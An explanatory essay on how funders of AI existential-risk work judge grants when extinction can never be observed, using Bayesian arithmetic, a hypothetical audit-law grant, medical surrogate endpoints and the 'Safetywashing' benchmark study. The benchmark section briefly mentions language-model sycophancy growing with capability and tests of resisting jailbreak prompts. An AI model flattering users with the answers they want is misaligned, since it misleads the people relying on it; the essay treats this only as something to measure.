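# How funders can learn which interventions reduce existential risk when the catastrophe is never observed

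## Why a funder never sees whether extinction was prevented

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or some other loss of humanity's prospects that is just as permanent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual form in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he counted a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His examples included nuclear war, engineered viruses and a superintelligent machine with the wrong goals.

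Over the past decade, a few philanthropic funders have paid for work to make human extinction less likely, and most of that money now goes to reducing the dangers of artificial intelligence. These funders lack outcome feedback, which means seeing whether an intervention's intended result occurred and using that to choose better next time. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, and if none occurs, funders still cannot tell whether their grants helped prevent it.

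### The funders and the work they pay for

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest of these funders. It was called Open Philanthropy until it announced the change in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* (2025). Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

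Longview Philanthropy advises donors who give more than $1 million a year and also runs its own funds. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of who funds what, puts Longview's AI safety funding at about $60 million for 2025 and $350 million for 2026. The 2026 figure is a guess, made by doubling half a year's growth in a running total on Longview's website, so it could be far from the actual amount.

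The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds, chiefly for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators recommended $34.33 million in 2025 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) classifies about $29 million of that as going to AI. The fund expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026.

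The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a much smaller scale, often giving individuals or new projects their first grant. Since 2017 it has made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, and it is now closing. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*.

The money pays for technical research, policy work and training. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offers grants, typically of $200,000 to $2 million a year, for research on law, international coordination and strategy. In 2025 Tallinn's evaluators recommended $289,000 for MATS, a programme that places new researchers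 with experienced mentors.

### What a bednet funder can count

The same donors also pay for mosquito nets. Global health, including malaria, has received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest grant ever to the Against Malaria Foundation, for net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, according to the charity's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026).

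The foundation's website lists about 474 million nets funded and about 853 million people protected so far. Neither number measures lives saved, but researchers can estimate lives saved by drawing lots to decide which villages receive nets first, then comparing how many children die in each group. The villages still waiting for nets show roughly what would have happened without the intervention, which is called the counterfactual.

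Take a hypothetical district where 10% of small children die without nets and 9% die with them. A trial with about 13,500 children in each group would have a four in five chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. The researchers would expect some 1,350 deaths in one group and 1,215 in the other. (Drawing lots by village would call for more children, because neighbours share the same mosquitoes.)

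Funders can estimate the cost of saving a life because deaths can be counted. *Tehnološka podjetja napovedujejo največji val vlaganj v dobrodelnost*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts the cost of saving a child's life at about $5,000 and warns that it may rise to $15,000 or more in the coming years. GiveWell, which recommends health charities to donors, has set its bar for funding at eight times the cost-effectiveness of a fixed benchmark. Such estimates involve plenty of guesswork, but a trial can prove parts of them wrong, and funders can then move their money. Funders have no count of extinctions on which to base an estimate of how an AI safety grant affects the risk of extinction.

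### Three separate obstacles

Three obstacles keep a funder from counting prevented extinctions. They are easy to confuse, and a method that overcomes one may not help with the others.

If a funder's programme failed and humanity went extinct, no one would be left to find out. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since neither winning nor losing would bring a payout. His definition of existential risk also covers some catastrophes that people would survive, such as one after which humanity could never develop any further. The survivors might then know that prevention had failed, but it would be too late to use that knowledge to protect humanity's future.

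An existential catastrophe can also happen only once. Even an observer on another planet would have only one case to record, and nobody can work out a rate from a single case. Insurers know how often houses burn down because they have observed many houses.

A funder also never sees what would have happened without its grant (the counterfactual), and this problem is not unique to extinction. A mother whose child slept under a bed net and survived cannot know whether the child would have died without it. Millions of people observe elections, which recur every few years, but nobody sees how a vote would have gone without a particular donor. Researchers who study bed nets address this by comparing many children who had nets with many who did not. A funder trying to prevent extinction has no comparison group because there is only one world.

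Bostrom argued that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error. They handle ordinary hazards by seeing what happens, limiting the damage and doing better next time. Their attitudes and institutions developed around recurring dangers, from influenza and earthquakes to industrial accidents such as Bhopal. An existential catastrophe leaves no next time, so Bostrom called for foresight and a willingness to act early and accept the sacrifices involved.

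The argument rules out learning from the catastrophe itself. This is a weaker claim than the view, taken up much later, that nothing can be learned at all. Bostrom accepted that small meteor impacts help scientists estimate the chance of a large one, though he thought most of the serious risks had no such precedent. He also left open what foresight should be checked against, which matters to funders because acting early is useful only if they pick an action that works.

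### How much survival counts as evidence

Survival is evidence of whether an intervention reduced the risk, but very weak evidence. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence as how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

Take a hypothetical programme that, if it works, cuts the risk of existential catastrophe over some period from 10% to 9%. If it does not work, the risk stays at 10%. The period ends and humanity is still here. That observation had a probability of 0.91 if the programme works and 0.90 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is

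0.91 / 0.90 ≈ 1.011

Bayes' rule multiplies the funder's earlier odds by this number. A funder who was 50% confident that the programme works should now be 50.3% confident, since 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.90) = 0.503.

A ratio of 10 would be respectable evidence, enough to lift the same funder from 50% to 91%. To get there from survival alone, the funder would need to watch *n* independent worlds, all running the programme and all surviving, where

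(0.91 / 0.90)ⁿ = 10, so *n* = ln 10 / ln (0.91 / 0.90) ≈ 208

A stronger programme helps less than one might expect.

| Risk without the programme | Risk if it works | Likelihood ratio from survival | Confidence after starting at 50% | Surviving worlds needed for a ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1.011 | 50.3% | 208 |
| 10% | 5% | 1.056 | 51.4% | 43 |
| 10% | 0% | 1.111 | 52.6% | 22 |
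| 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 60% | 6 |

If the risk without the programme is *r* and the programme reduces it by *d*, the chance of survival with the programme divided by the chance without it is 1 + *d* / (1 − *r*). When survival was likely anyway, *d* cannot be large, so the ratio stays close to 1. The same arithmetic limits what funders can learn about any rare disaster from years in which it doesn't happen. It also makes harm hard to detect. If a programme raised the risk from 10% to 11%, the ratio would be 0.989, and the funder's confidence would fall from 50% to 49.7%, which is too small a drop to act on.

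A catastrophe would be stronger evidence than survival, but nobody could use it. Its probability is 0.09 if the programme works and 0.10 if it does not, so observing one would lower a 50% prior that the programme works to 47.4%, more than nine times the shift that survival produces.

Arguably, even 1.011 is too high. Anyone who checks whether humanity survived will find that it did, whether or not the programme worked, so on this view the ratio is exactly 1 and survival is no evidence about the programme. The usual reply is that a prisoner who survives a firing squad can reasonably wonder whether the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death. The reply seems right, but it makes very little difference to a funder, because even a ratio of 1.011 is almost no evidence.

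The first atomic bomb test had much the same structure. Bostrom counts it as the first man-made existential risk, because some people at the time feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The atmosphere didn't ignite, but that outcome was certain if ignition was impossible and 99% probable if the chance of ignition was, say, one in a hundred, which again gives a ratio of about 1.01. The safe test alone would therefore have been almost no evidence that ignition was impossible, and people are now confident that it was because of what they know about physics.

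### What remains in view

Evaluators commonly sort what a programme does into four levels. Activities are the things that staff do with the money. Outputs are what those activities directly produce, and outcomes are the changes in other people's behaviour or circumstances that follow. Impact is the difference made to the thing that finally matters, measured against the counterfactual. (The "outcome" in outcome feedback is that final result, so the word has a narrower sense in this list.)

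| Level | Bednet programme | AI safety training programme | What the AI funder can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities | Staff buy and ship nets | Staff recruit students and run courses | Nearly all of it |
| Outputs | Nets delivered | People trained, papers finished | Nearly all of it |
| Outcomes | Children sleep under nets and fewer catch malaria | Graduates take safety jobs, a developer adopts a new test | Many of the changes, but often not whether the grant caused them |
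| Impact | Fewer children die than would have died without nets | Existential catastrophe becomes less probable | None of it directly |

Funders of AI safety therefore rely on the measures in the upper rows and on judgement. Coefficient Giving describes its dollar totals as a proxy for whether it is finding good opportunities and agreeing to them faster, and says that moving money is not the goal. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sets its amounts from evaluators' estimates of how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation, but nobody can later check those estimates against a count of catastrophes avoided. Longview Philanthropy says that organisations receiving money through it agree to answer follow-up questions, but they can only report what they are able to see.

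Funders who rely on rare successes have the most difficulty learning which grants reduced existential risk. The Transformative AI Fund expects most of its grants to return little or nothing and an occasional "home run" to make up for the rest. A venture capitalist who makes that bet learns from the share price which company succeeded, but an AI safety funder may see that a grantee has grown, or that researchers cite its papers, without learning whether it reduced the risk. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker describes renewing past grants with a special focus on scaling up "the best performers", which has to mean the best at something the funder can observe. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers chose to retire its name along with the team, and one of them explains in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that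 the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people.

The upper rows can still be useful. An observation that is twice as probable if a programme lowers the risk as it is if the programme does nothing would provide as much evidence as the survival of about 63 worlds. It could be a test result, a law, an accident that stopped short of disaster, or a well-founded forecast. But it is difficult to show that any such observation is twice as probable when the risk is falling, because nobody has ever observed the risk fall. This leaves open whether such indirect evidence can replace outcome feedback.

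## Writing down the steps from a grant to a lower risk

A funder who will never see whether a grant prevented extinction can still write down the causal steps by which they expect it to reduce the risk, then check whichever steps are visible. Evaluators call this written account a theory of change. A logic model is a one-page version that lists, in order, the inputs (such as money and staff), activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. The full theory of change also gives the reasons for expecting each step to bring about the next.

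### Working from both ends

In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) describes a case in which grants seem to have led to a lower risk. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote its report, and Carnegie's president arranged for them to present it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

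All of these steps left a public record, although nobody can count the bombs that terrorists would otherwise have obtained. Nunn said the report had an "astounding effect" on him and other senators. But Carter and a co-author later wrote that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when Carter briefed them. A useful theory of change therefore describes what would happen both with and without the grant.

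A funder can write down these steps in advance by starting from the catastrophe and working back. Suppose an AI developer releases a system with a flaw that leads to disaster. Either nobody found the flaw before release, or somebody did and the developer released the system anyway. A competent outsider with access to the system might have found the flaw, and a law could have required the developer to give them that access.

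The funder also works forward from the grant. A campaign group hires staff, drafts a bill, finds sponsors and wins votes. That takes the account as far as a new law, but the part worked out backward from the lower risk starts with a skilled auditor testing a system. Between the two, a regulator has to write standards, somebody has to train enough auditors, and developers have to give them access early enough to delay a release. A funder who works from only one end can easily miss these steps.

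For each link, the funder then writes down the assumption behind it, specifically enough for someone to dispute. The funder also estimates the probability that the link holds with and without the grant, and notes what anyone could observe and when.

### A hypothetical grant for mandatory audits

A hypothetical grant of $2 million goes to a group campaigning for a law that would require independent audits of the companies building the most advanced AI systems. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have happened.

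| Link | Assumption | With the grant | Without it | What anyone can observe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bill passes | The campaign can change enough votes | 0.30 | 0.20 | The vote |
| The audits are competent | The regulator sets demanding standards and enough skilled auditors exist | 0.5 | 0.5 | Auditors' access, and how many deliberately planted flaws they find |
| They catch a dangerous flaw that everyone else would have missed | Auditors' methods can find such flaws before release | 0.2 | 0.2 | Flaws found, but not flaws missed |
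| The developer fixes it | The regulator can block a release, or the developer chooses to act | 0.5 | 0.5 | The result of a second test |
| The flaw would have caused an existential catastrophe | One flaw in one system can do that much damage | 0.02 | 0.02 | Nothing |
| All five | | 0.0003 | 0.0002 | |

The grant changes only the first link, so its effect is

(0.30 − 0.20) × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0001

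If a $2 million grant lowers existential risk by one chance in 10,000, or 0.01 percentage points, the funder pays $200 million per percentage point of risk removed.

The price of $200 million per point is a very uncertain estimate rather than a measurement. If the 0.10 gain in the bill's chances and the other four numbers were each too high by a factor of two, the true price would be 32 times higher, or $6.4 billion per point. If all five were too low by the same factor, it would be $6.25 million. The five numbers are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction and by the same factor.

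The table is more useful for comparing similar grants. A funder choosing between two campaigns for the same law can ignore the bottom four links, because any mistake in them affects both campaigns equally. It only has to judge which group is more likely to get the bill passed. Comparing the campaign with a grant for technical research is much harder because it requires the numbers the funder knows least about.

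The price also can't stay the same as spending grows. At $200 million per percentage point, $1 billion would remove five points of risk. Someone who thinks the total risk from AI is 5% would have to believe that $1 billion could eliminate it.

### What the multiplication leaves out

The campaign might have an effect even if the bill fails. Suppose in 5% of those cases it embarrasses developers into accepting audits as good as the law would have required. The bill fails 70% of the time with the grant, so this route adds 0.035 to the original 0.10, and the cost falls to about $148 million per point. Developers who expect an audit may also look harder for flaws themselves. The auditors would then find very little, so the third link would seem to have failed even though the law was working.

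Weak audits could do harm. A developer might release a system it would otherwise have held back, because an auditor who barely understood the system had approved it. If a law with incompetent audits raised the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the grant's net effect would halve and its cost would double to $400 million per percentage point. At 0.2 percentage points the grant would have no net effect, and above that it would increase the risk of extinction.

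The links may also depend on one another in ways the table doesn't show. Bills that pass only because of the grant may be weaker than bills that would have passed without it, since sponsors often make concessions to win the last few votes. If audits under these laws had only a 0.2 chance of being competent, the effect would fall to 0.004 percentage points and the cost would rise to $500 million per percentage point.

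Dependence can also make a chain look too weak. Imagine that there is an even chance that the government will take AI risk seriously. If it does, audits have a 0.9 chance of being competent and developers have a 0.9 chance of fixing what they find. If it doesn't, both chances are 0.1. Each link averages 0.5, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. But the true chance that both hold is

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

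If the grant helps the bill equally in both cases, the price would be about $122 million per point. The table avoids this mistake only if the person filling it in estimates each link assuming the earlier ones held, which is harder than it sounds.

Sceptics can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into enough steps, giving each a modest probability and ignoring other ways of reaching the same end. Supporters can overestimate a plan's chances because a detailed story often seems more believable than a vague one. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten happening is only about 35%.

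Leaving out a step can inflate a plan's estimated effect even more. Research on detecting deception in AI systems reduces the risk only if a developer or government uses the results, but it's easy to draw an arrow straight from "paper published" to "safer systems". The audit table also omits two steps. The law has to survive challenges in court, and the regulator has to receive enough money to enforce it. Giving each of these a 0.7 chance would cut the estimated effect roughly in half.

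Before filling in the table, a funder can guess the whole effect in one step, then compare that guess with the table's result. Either or both may be wrong, but a large gap can usually be traced to a particular link.

### Goals that might make things worse

Mandatory auditing is an intermediate goal, meaning one more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single intervention. Several campaigns could pursue it, and funders often choose goals like this before choosing grants.

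For many such goals, Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether success would lower the risk or raise it, a problem he called sign uncertainty. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less of a fight over fixed resources, or it might leave less time to make the technology safe.

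He illustrated the cost with two imaginary grants of $1 million. One has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of doing nothing, so its expected benefit is 40 units, at $25,000 each. The other has the same 40% chance of success, but also a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected benefit is

0.4 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 20

so each unit costs $50,000. The second grant is still worth something, and it's twice as likely to do good as harm. But a funder with a minimum return per dollar may have to reject it. Muehlhauser's employer was willing to back long shots, and he pointed out that this approach can tolerate many more grants that achieve nothing than grants that backfire.

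Uncertainty about whether a goal would raise or lower the risk was often enough to rule it out. The funder instead supported training and advice for governments and companies, efforts to bring capable people into the field, and research into which goals were worth pursuing. It also funded research and advocacy on the few goals it had come to favour, such as better methods for establishing that an advanced AI system is safe. Muehlhauser gave no fixed list of goals, because his views on how each would affect the outcome were still changing.

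These choices reduced the problem but didn't remove it. People who enter the field with a funder's help will later pursue their own goals, some of which may be harmful. Muehlhauser thought sign uncertainty was less common in technical alignment research, but he didn't claim it was absent there.

In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with experienced people and had found "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. They didn't even agree on whether faster AI progress would raise or lower existential risk. He suspected there was less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

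### Asking 229 people about 53 goals

His funder then commissioned a survey from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises funders and other institutions. For the *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, researchers wrote to 229 people in October and November 2022, and 107 (47%) replied. They chose people they believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance and its long-term effects, so the sample was not meant to represent AI experts in general.

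The survey defined an intermediate goal in much the same way, and gave developing cheaper malaria vaccines as a comparable goal in global health. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 goals, and they could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity could get through the arrival of very powerful AI with good long-term results. They estimated when that AI would arrive and how likely an AI catastrophe was.

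The public announcement describes these questions but gives no ratings for the goals. MichaelA and MaxRa (2023), who posted the survey under those usernames, at first shared a summary only on request. That July they opened the folder to anyone with the link, but still asked readers to follow a policy on sharing its contents. Oliver Guest, who also worked at Rethink Priorities, reported one finding publicly in *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, which was that many of the measures people were excited about seemed hard to carry out quickly. This matters to a funder who expects governments to act only after a scare, when there may be little time left.

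Another survey suggests much wider agreement. In *New Survey*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. All but one of the practices had majority support, and support for outside audits of AI models was very strong. But it is easier to agree that companies should accept audits than to agree that a campaign to require them would lower the risk, let alone that the campaign is a better use of $2 million than something else.

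Surveys that force people to make trade-offs can produce strange answers. A critic of *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* objected that its respondents seemed almost indifferent between improving US AI policy by 5% and gaining 13 technical academics. The critic, who admitted to being biased, thought the respondents greatly underrated a government that can make binding rules for all the leading developers.

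### Should funders derive their goals instead?

Some critics think surveys are the wrong way to find good goals, because surveys mostly collect opinions people already hold and the best goal may be one nobody has thought of. They would instead start from a threat model, a description of how the catastrophe could come about, and reason back to what might prevent it. Other people would then criticize the reasoning and look for obstacles. These critics accept that surveys can help people learn what others in their field believe, but they see that as a separate purpose.

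Rethink Priorities hoped its survey would widen the range of options people consider and direct later research, and never presented it as a substitute for this work. Deriving goals has also proved difficult. Muehlhauser wrote that he and several others had tried for years without getting much closer to an answer, because the conclusions depend on many factors and few researchers have studied more than a handful of them in depth.

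The derivation needs a theory of victory, which is an account of how the danger should end, as well as a threat model. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* notes that researchers have done much less work on theories of victory than on threat models. People who agree about the danger may still want different laws if their theories of victory differ. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue that the right policy objectives depend greatly on the theory of victory.

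In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh tried the critics' approach by tracing policies through four broad futures, ranging from an unrestrained race between companies to an international agreement to slow AI development. He was fully comfortable with only a few specific proposals, including a congressional committee on advanced AI and a register of AI chips.

Export controls on chips did not make that list, because whether they raise or lower risk depends on what the United States and China want. If China is reluctant to make a deal, a stronger American position could lead it to negotiate. If both countries already want a deal, making a race safer for the United States could leave less room for an agreement. By contrast, Muehlhauser, in *lukeprog's quick takes*, listed chip export controls among examples of arguably concrete progress on the worst AI risks.

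The critics are right that only a causal argument can establish whether a goal would help. If 107 people have read the same few arguments, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 107 independent judgements would be. But Marsh's example shows that careful derivation can end in the same uncertainty. The derivation does produce a specific question that someone could investigate (here, how much each country wants a deal). A survey can supply goals to examine and show where people disagree, but the funder still has to write out the causal steps for each goal.

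### Revising the goals

ChatGPT appeared just after the survey closed. A Rethink Priorities researcher later warned that the results might seem to have odd omissions, because ChatGPT and other events had greatly changed what AI governance work was possible.

By April 2023 Muehlhauser was prepared to name some goals. In *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), he favoured licences for developing the most advanced AI models and compulsory safety testing, including some evaluation by an independent auditor. He stressed that these were personal views and that any of the 12 ideas might do more harm than good. A year earlier he had weakly supported subsidies for American chip factories and AI research, but he now thought they were probably harmful because they might bring powerful AI sooner. He said that more analysis could change his mind back.

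In 2025 Berger and Oehlsen set out his funder's broader strategy in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*. They divided the work into visibility, safeguards and capacity. Visibility means learning what AI systems can do, for example by testing them for dangerous abilities. Safeguards include technical protections and policy, and capacity means the people and institutions needed to respond. They still saw substantial uncertainty, and described their approach as "testing out different theories of change" and adapting to what they learned.

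They also continued to fund people who disagreed with one another. One group they had supported found that AI language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens. Another found that current models didn't substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. The two studies looked at somewhat different conditions, but a funder who had supported only one group might have become too confident about an important step between its grants and a lower risk.

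Coefficient Giving's emphasis in 2026 is on doing more, and on finding projects instead of waiting for applications. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that total giving rose by more than 50% in 2025, and announces "more proactive and ambitious grantmaking" for 2026. Through *Project Tailwind*, it invites founders to take on unsolved AI safety problems that no one else is responsible for. It has also given US AI policy to a separate team under Caleb Watney, while Muehlhauser's team concentrates on AI governance and international policy.

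The Survival and Flourishing Fund leaves more to its individual evaluators. Zvi (2025), who has evaluated applications for the fund three times, wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he had no time to investigate every promising application seriously and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. Such an evaluator is unlikely to write out all the steps from grant to lower risk for each applicant, so the grantee's own version may be the only one.

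A carefully written chain can still go out of date while the grant is running. Suppose that, a year into the audit campaign, developers begin accepting outside audits without a law, and it becomes clear that three quarters of the law's benefit would occur anyway. The effect of the grant falls to 0.0025 percentage points, and the cost rises to $800 million per point. The campaign's staff might still be working hard and winning votes, and they might not mention the change in their reports. The funder would notice it only by rechecking the column for what happens without the grant.

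## Choosing proxies and checking what they can stand in for

A funder who wants to recheck a causal chain needs something to measure at each link. A proxy is a measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Medicine has the clearest theory of when a proxy can replace the outcome. Trials that wait for patients to die are slow and expensive, so researchers often measure something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which they call a surrogate endpoint.

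### When a measurement can replace the outcome

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, set a strict standard. A test of whether a treatment changes the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it changes the true outcome, such as death. He turned this into conditions that researchers can check. Let λ be the rate at which patients die at time *t*, *S* the history of the surrogate up to then, and *x* the treatment. Then

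λ(*t*; *S*, *x*) = λ(*t*; *S*)

λ(*t*; *S*) ≠ λ(*t*)

The equation means that someone who knows a patient's surrogate history could not predict the risk of death any better by also learning which treatment the patient had. All of the treatment's effect on death has to pass through the surrogate. The inequality means only that the surrogate helps to predict death. (Prentice also had to exclude treatments whose good and bad effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly.)

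A measurement can predict an outcome without capturing a treatment's full effect on that outcome, as heart doctors discovered in the 1980s. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and three new drugs suppressed the irregular beats. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took these drugs, although nobody had yet tested whether they saved lives.

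The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this. Its investigators first gave patients the drugs, kept the roughly three quarters whose heartbeats improved, and randomly assigned them to stay on the drug or switch to a placebo. Although every patient in the comparison had done well on the proxy, the drugs more than doubled the death rate. After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), against 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%), according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. In the final count, reported in Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients had died on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo.

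A proxy can also capture the intended benefit but miss a harm. Fleming and DeMets describe a pooled analysis of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering diets and drugs. Cholesterol fell by 10% on average, and deaths from coronary heart disease fell by 9%. But deaths from other causes rose by 24%, leaving overall mortality 1% higher. A later trial of one drug, simvastatin, however, found a 30% fall in total mortality.

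A surrogate can therefore meet Prentice's standard for one set of treatments but not for another. Blood pressure might be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial of blood pressure drugs, but it would be useless for comparing drugs that lower cholesterol.

He also showed how hard it is to define a surrogate well. Researchers studying breast cancer screening wanted to count advanced cancers in place of deaths. Their definition of "advanced" had to be broad enough that the cancers it left out would kill almost nobody, but narrow enough that a woman with an advanced cancer faced the same risk whether or not she had been in the screening programme. Someone counting "serious flaws" in AI systems would have the same difficulty. A narrow definition leaves out flaws that could do great damage, while under a broad one the count can fall because developers fixed trivial flaws.

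*Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* calls Prentice's criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Researchers now also compare many completed trials to see whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also helped patients more. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) reports that blood pressure has passed this check for blood pressure drugs. Tumour shrinkage was a weaker surrogate in 24 trials of checkpoint inhibitors, which help the immune system attack cancer. Patients whose tumours shrink live longer, but the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57.

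Even in medicine, this evidence is often missing. Joshua Wallach and colleagues reviewed 37 surrogates that the US drug regulator lists for 32 chronic diseases, according to Emory University. They found no pooled analysis of trials for 59% of the surrogates, according to MDedge's *Follow-Up Outcomes Data Often Missing for FDA Drug Approvals*.

Researchers could fill those gaps by running more trials, but they can't run a trial with extinction as the outcome. Every proxy for existential risk therefore depends on an argument that nobody can fully check against outcomes.

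### What milestones can settle about the audit grant

The vote, the planted flaws and a second test can still provide useful evidence about the first four links of the hypothetical audit grant. If the developer's staff search the same system as the auditors, a tester can also count the planted flaws that only the auditors found, which is closer to what the third link requires.

The product of the first four numbers is 0.005, the chance that the campaign gets a dangerous flaw fixed that would otherwise have remained. The fifth number, the chance that this flaw would have caused an existential catastrophe, was 0.02, but a reasonable person could choose a far lower or higher number.

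| Chance that the flaw would have caused a catastrophe | Fall in existential risk | Cost per percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.0001 percentage points | $20 billion |
| 0.02 | 0.01 percentage points | $200 million |
| 0.2 | 0.1 percentage points | $20 million |

The cost varies a thousandfold, and none of the milestones would narrow that range. Suppose each of the first four numbers could also be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If all the errors are independent, the likely range for the grant's effect spans a factor of about 1,700:

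√(4 × 0.60² + 3²) ≈ 3.23, and 10^3.23 ≈ 1,700

(The 0.60 is the logarithm of a fourfold range, and the 3 that of a thousandfold range.) Learning the first four numbers exactly would reduce the factor only from 1,700 to 1,000.

Milestones are much better at exposing a bad grant than at confirming a good one. If the auditors find none of 40 planted flaws, their chance of finding any one flaw of that kind is probably below 8%, and the law would do little through this route, whatever the fifth number is. If they find all 40, the funder has ruled out one way for the grant to fail but still doesn't know whether the grant is worth $2 million.

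### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers often measure the safety of AI models with benchmarks, which are fixed, scored sets of questions or tasks. Funders like benchmarks because they are cheap to run and their results are easy to compare. But more capable models do better on most tests, including many described as safety tests.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capabilities. They collected 26 chat models' scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differ most. That combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's position on it became its capabilities score. They then correlated the models' ranking on capabilities with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation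 of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

| Benchmark | What a safer model does | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts, in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
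| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids American stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to defeat its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Avoids repeating the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for making biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. About half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety gains. They name grant applications as one cause, because researchers have a reason to describe ordinary work in terms that appeal to safety funders.

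Suppose a funder pays for a method meant to make models more truthful, and the developer's next model scores higher on TruthfulQA. If the score would rise 95% of the time when the method works and 90% when it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The funder has learned very little, because the next model would probably have scored higher anyway.

Benchmarks that correlate negatively with capability can be more informative. Sycophancy got worse as models became more capable, so if a funder's grantee kept it steady in a much stronger model, that probably wouldn't have happened on its own. But a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because a test that scored models at random would have one too.

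The way researchers calculate a score can matter as much as its subject. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure of it is the Brier score, where lower is better. If *c* is the model's confidence and *a* is the share of those answers that are correct, then

Brier score = average of (*a* − *c*)² + average of *a*(1 − *a*)

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. A hypothetical model that is always 80% confident and right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16. Another that is always 90% confident and right 98% of the time is less well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.026, because it makes fewer mistakes. Among chat models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with Brier score results, but only 0.20 with a measure based on the calibration part alone.

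A funder can avoid much of this problem by comparing the same model with and without the method. Ren and colleagues doubt that a general norm of making this comparison would last, since people feel pressure to raise a popular score by any means. A single funder can secure the comparison more easily by writing it into the grant.

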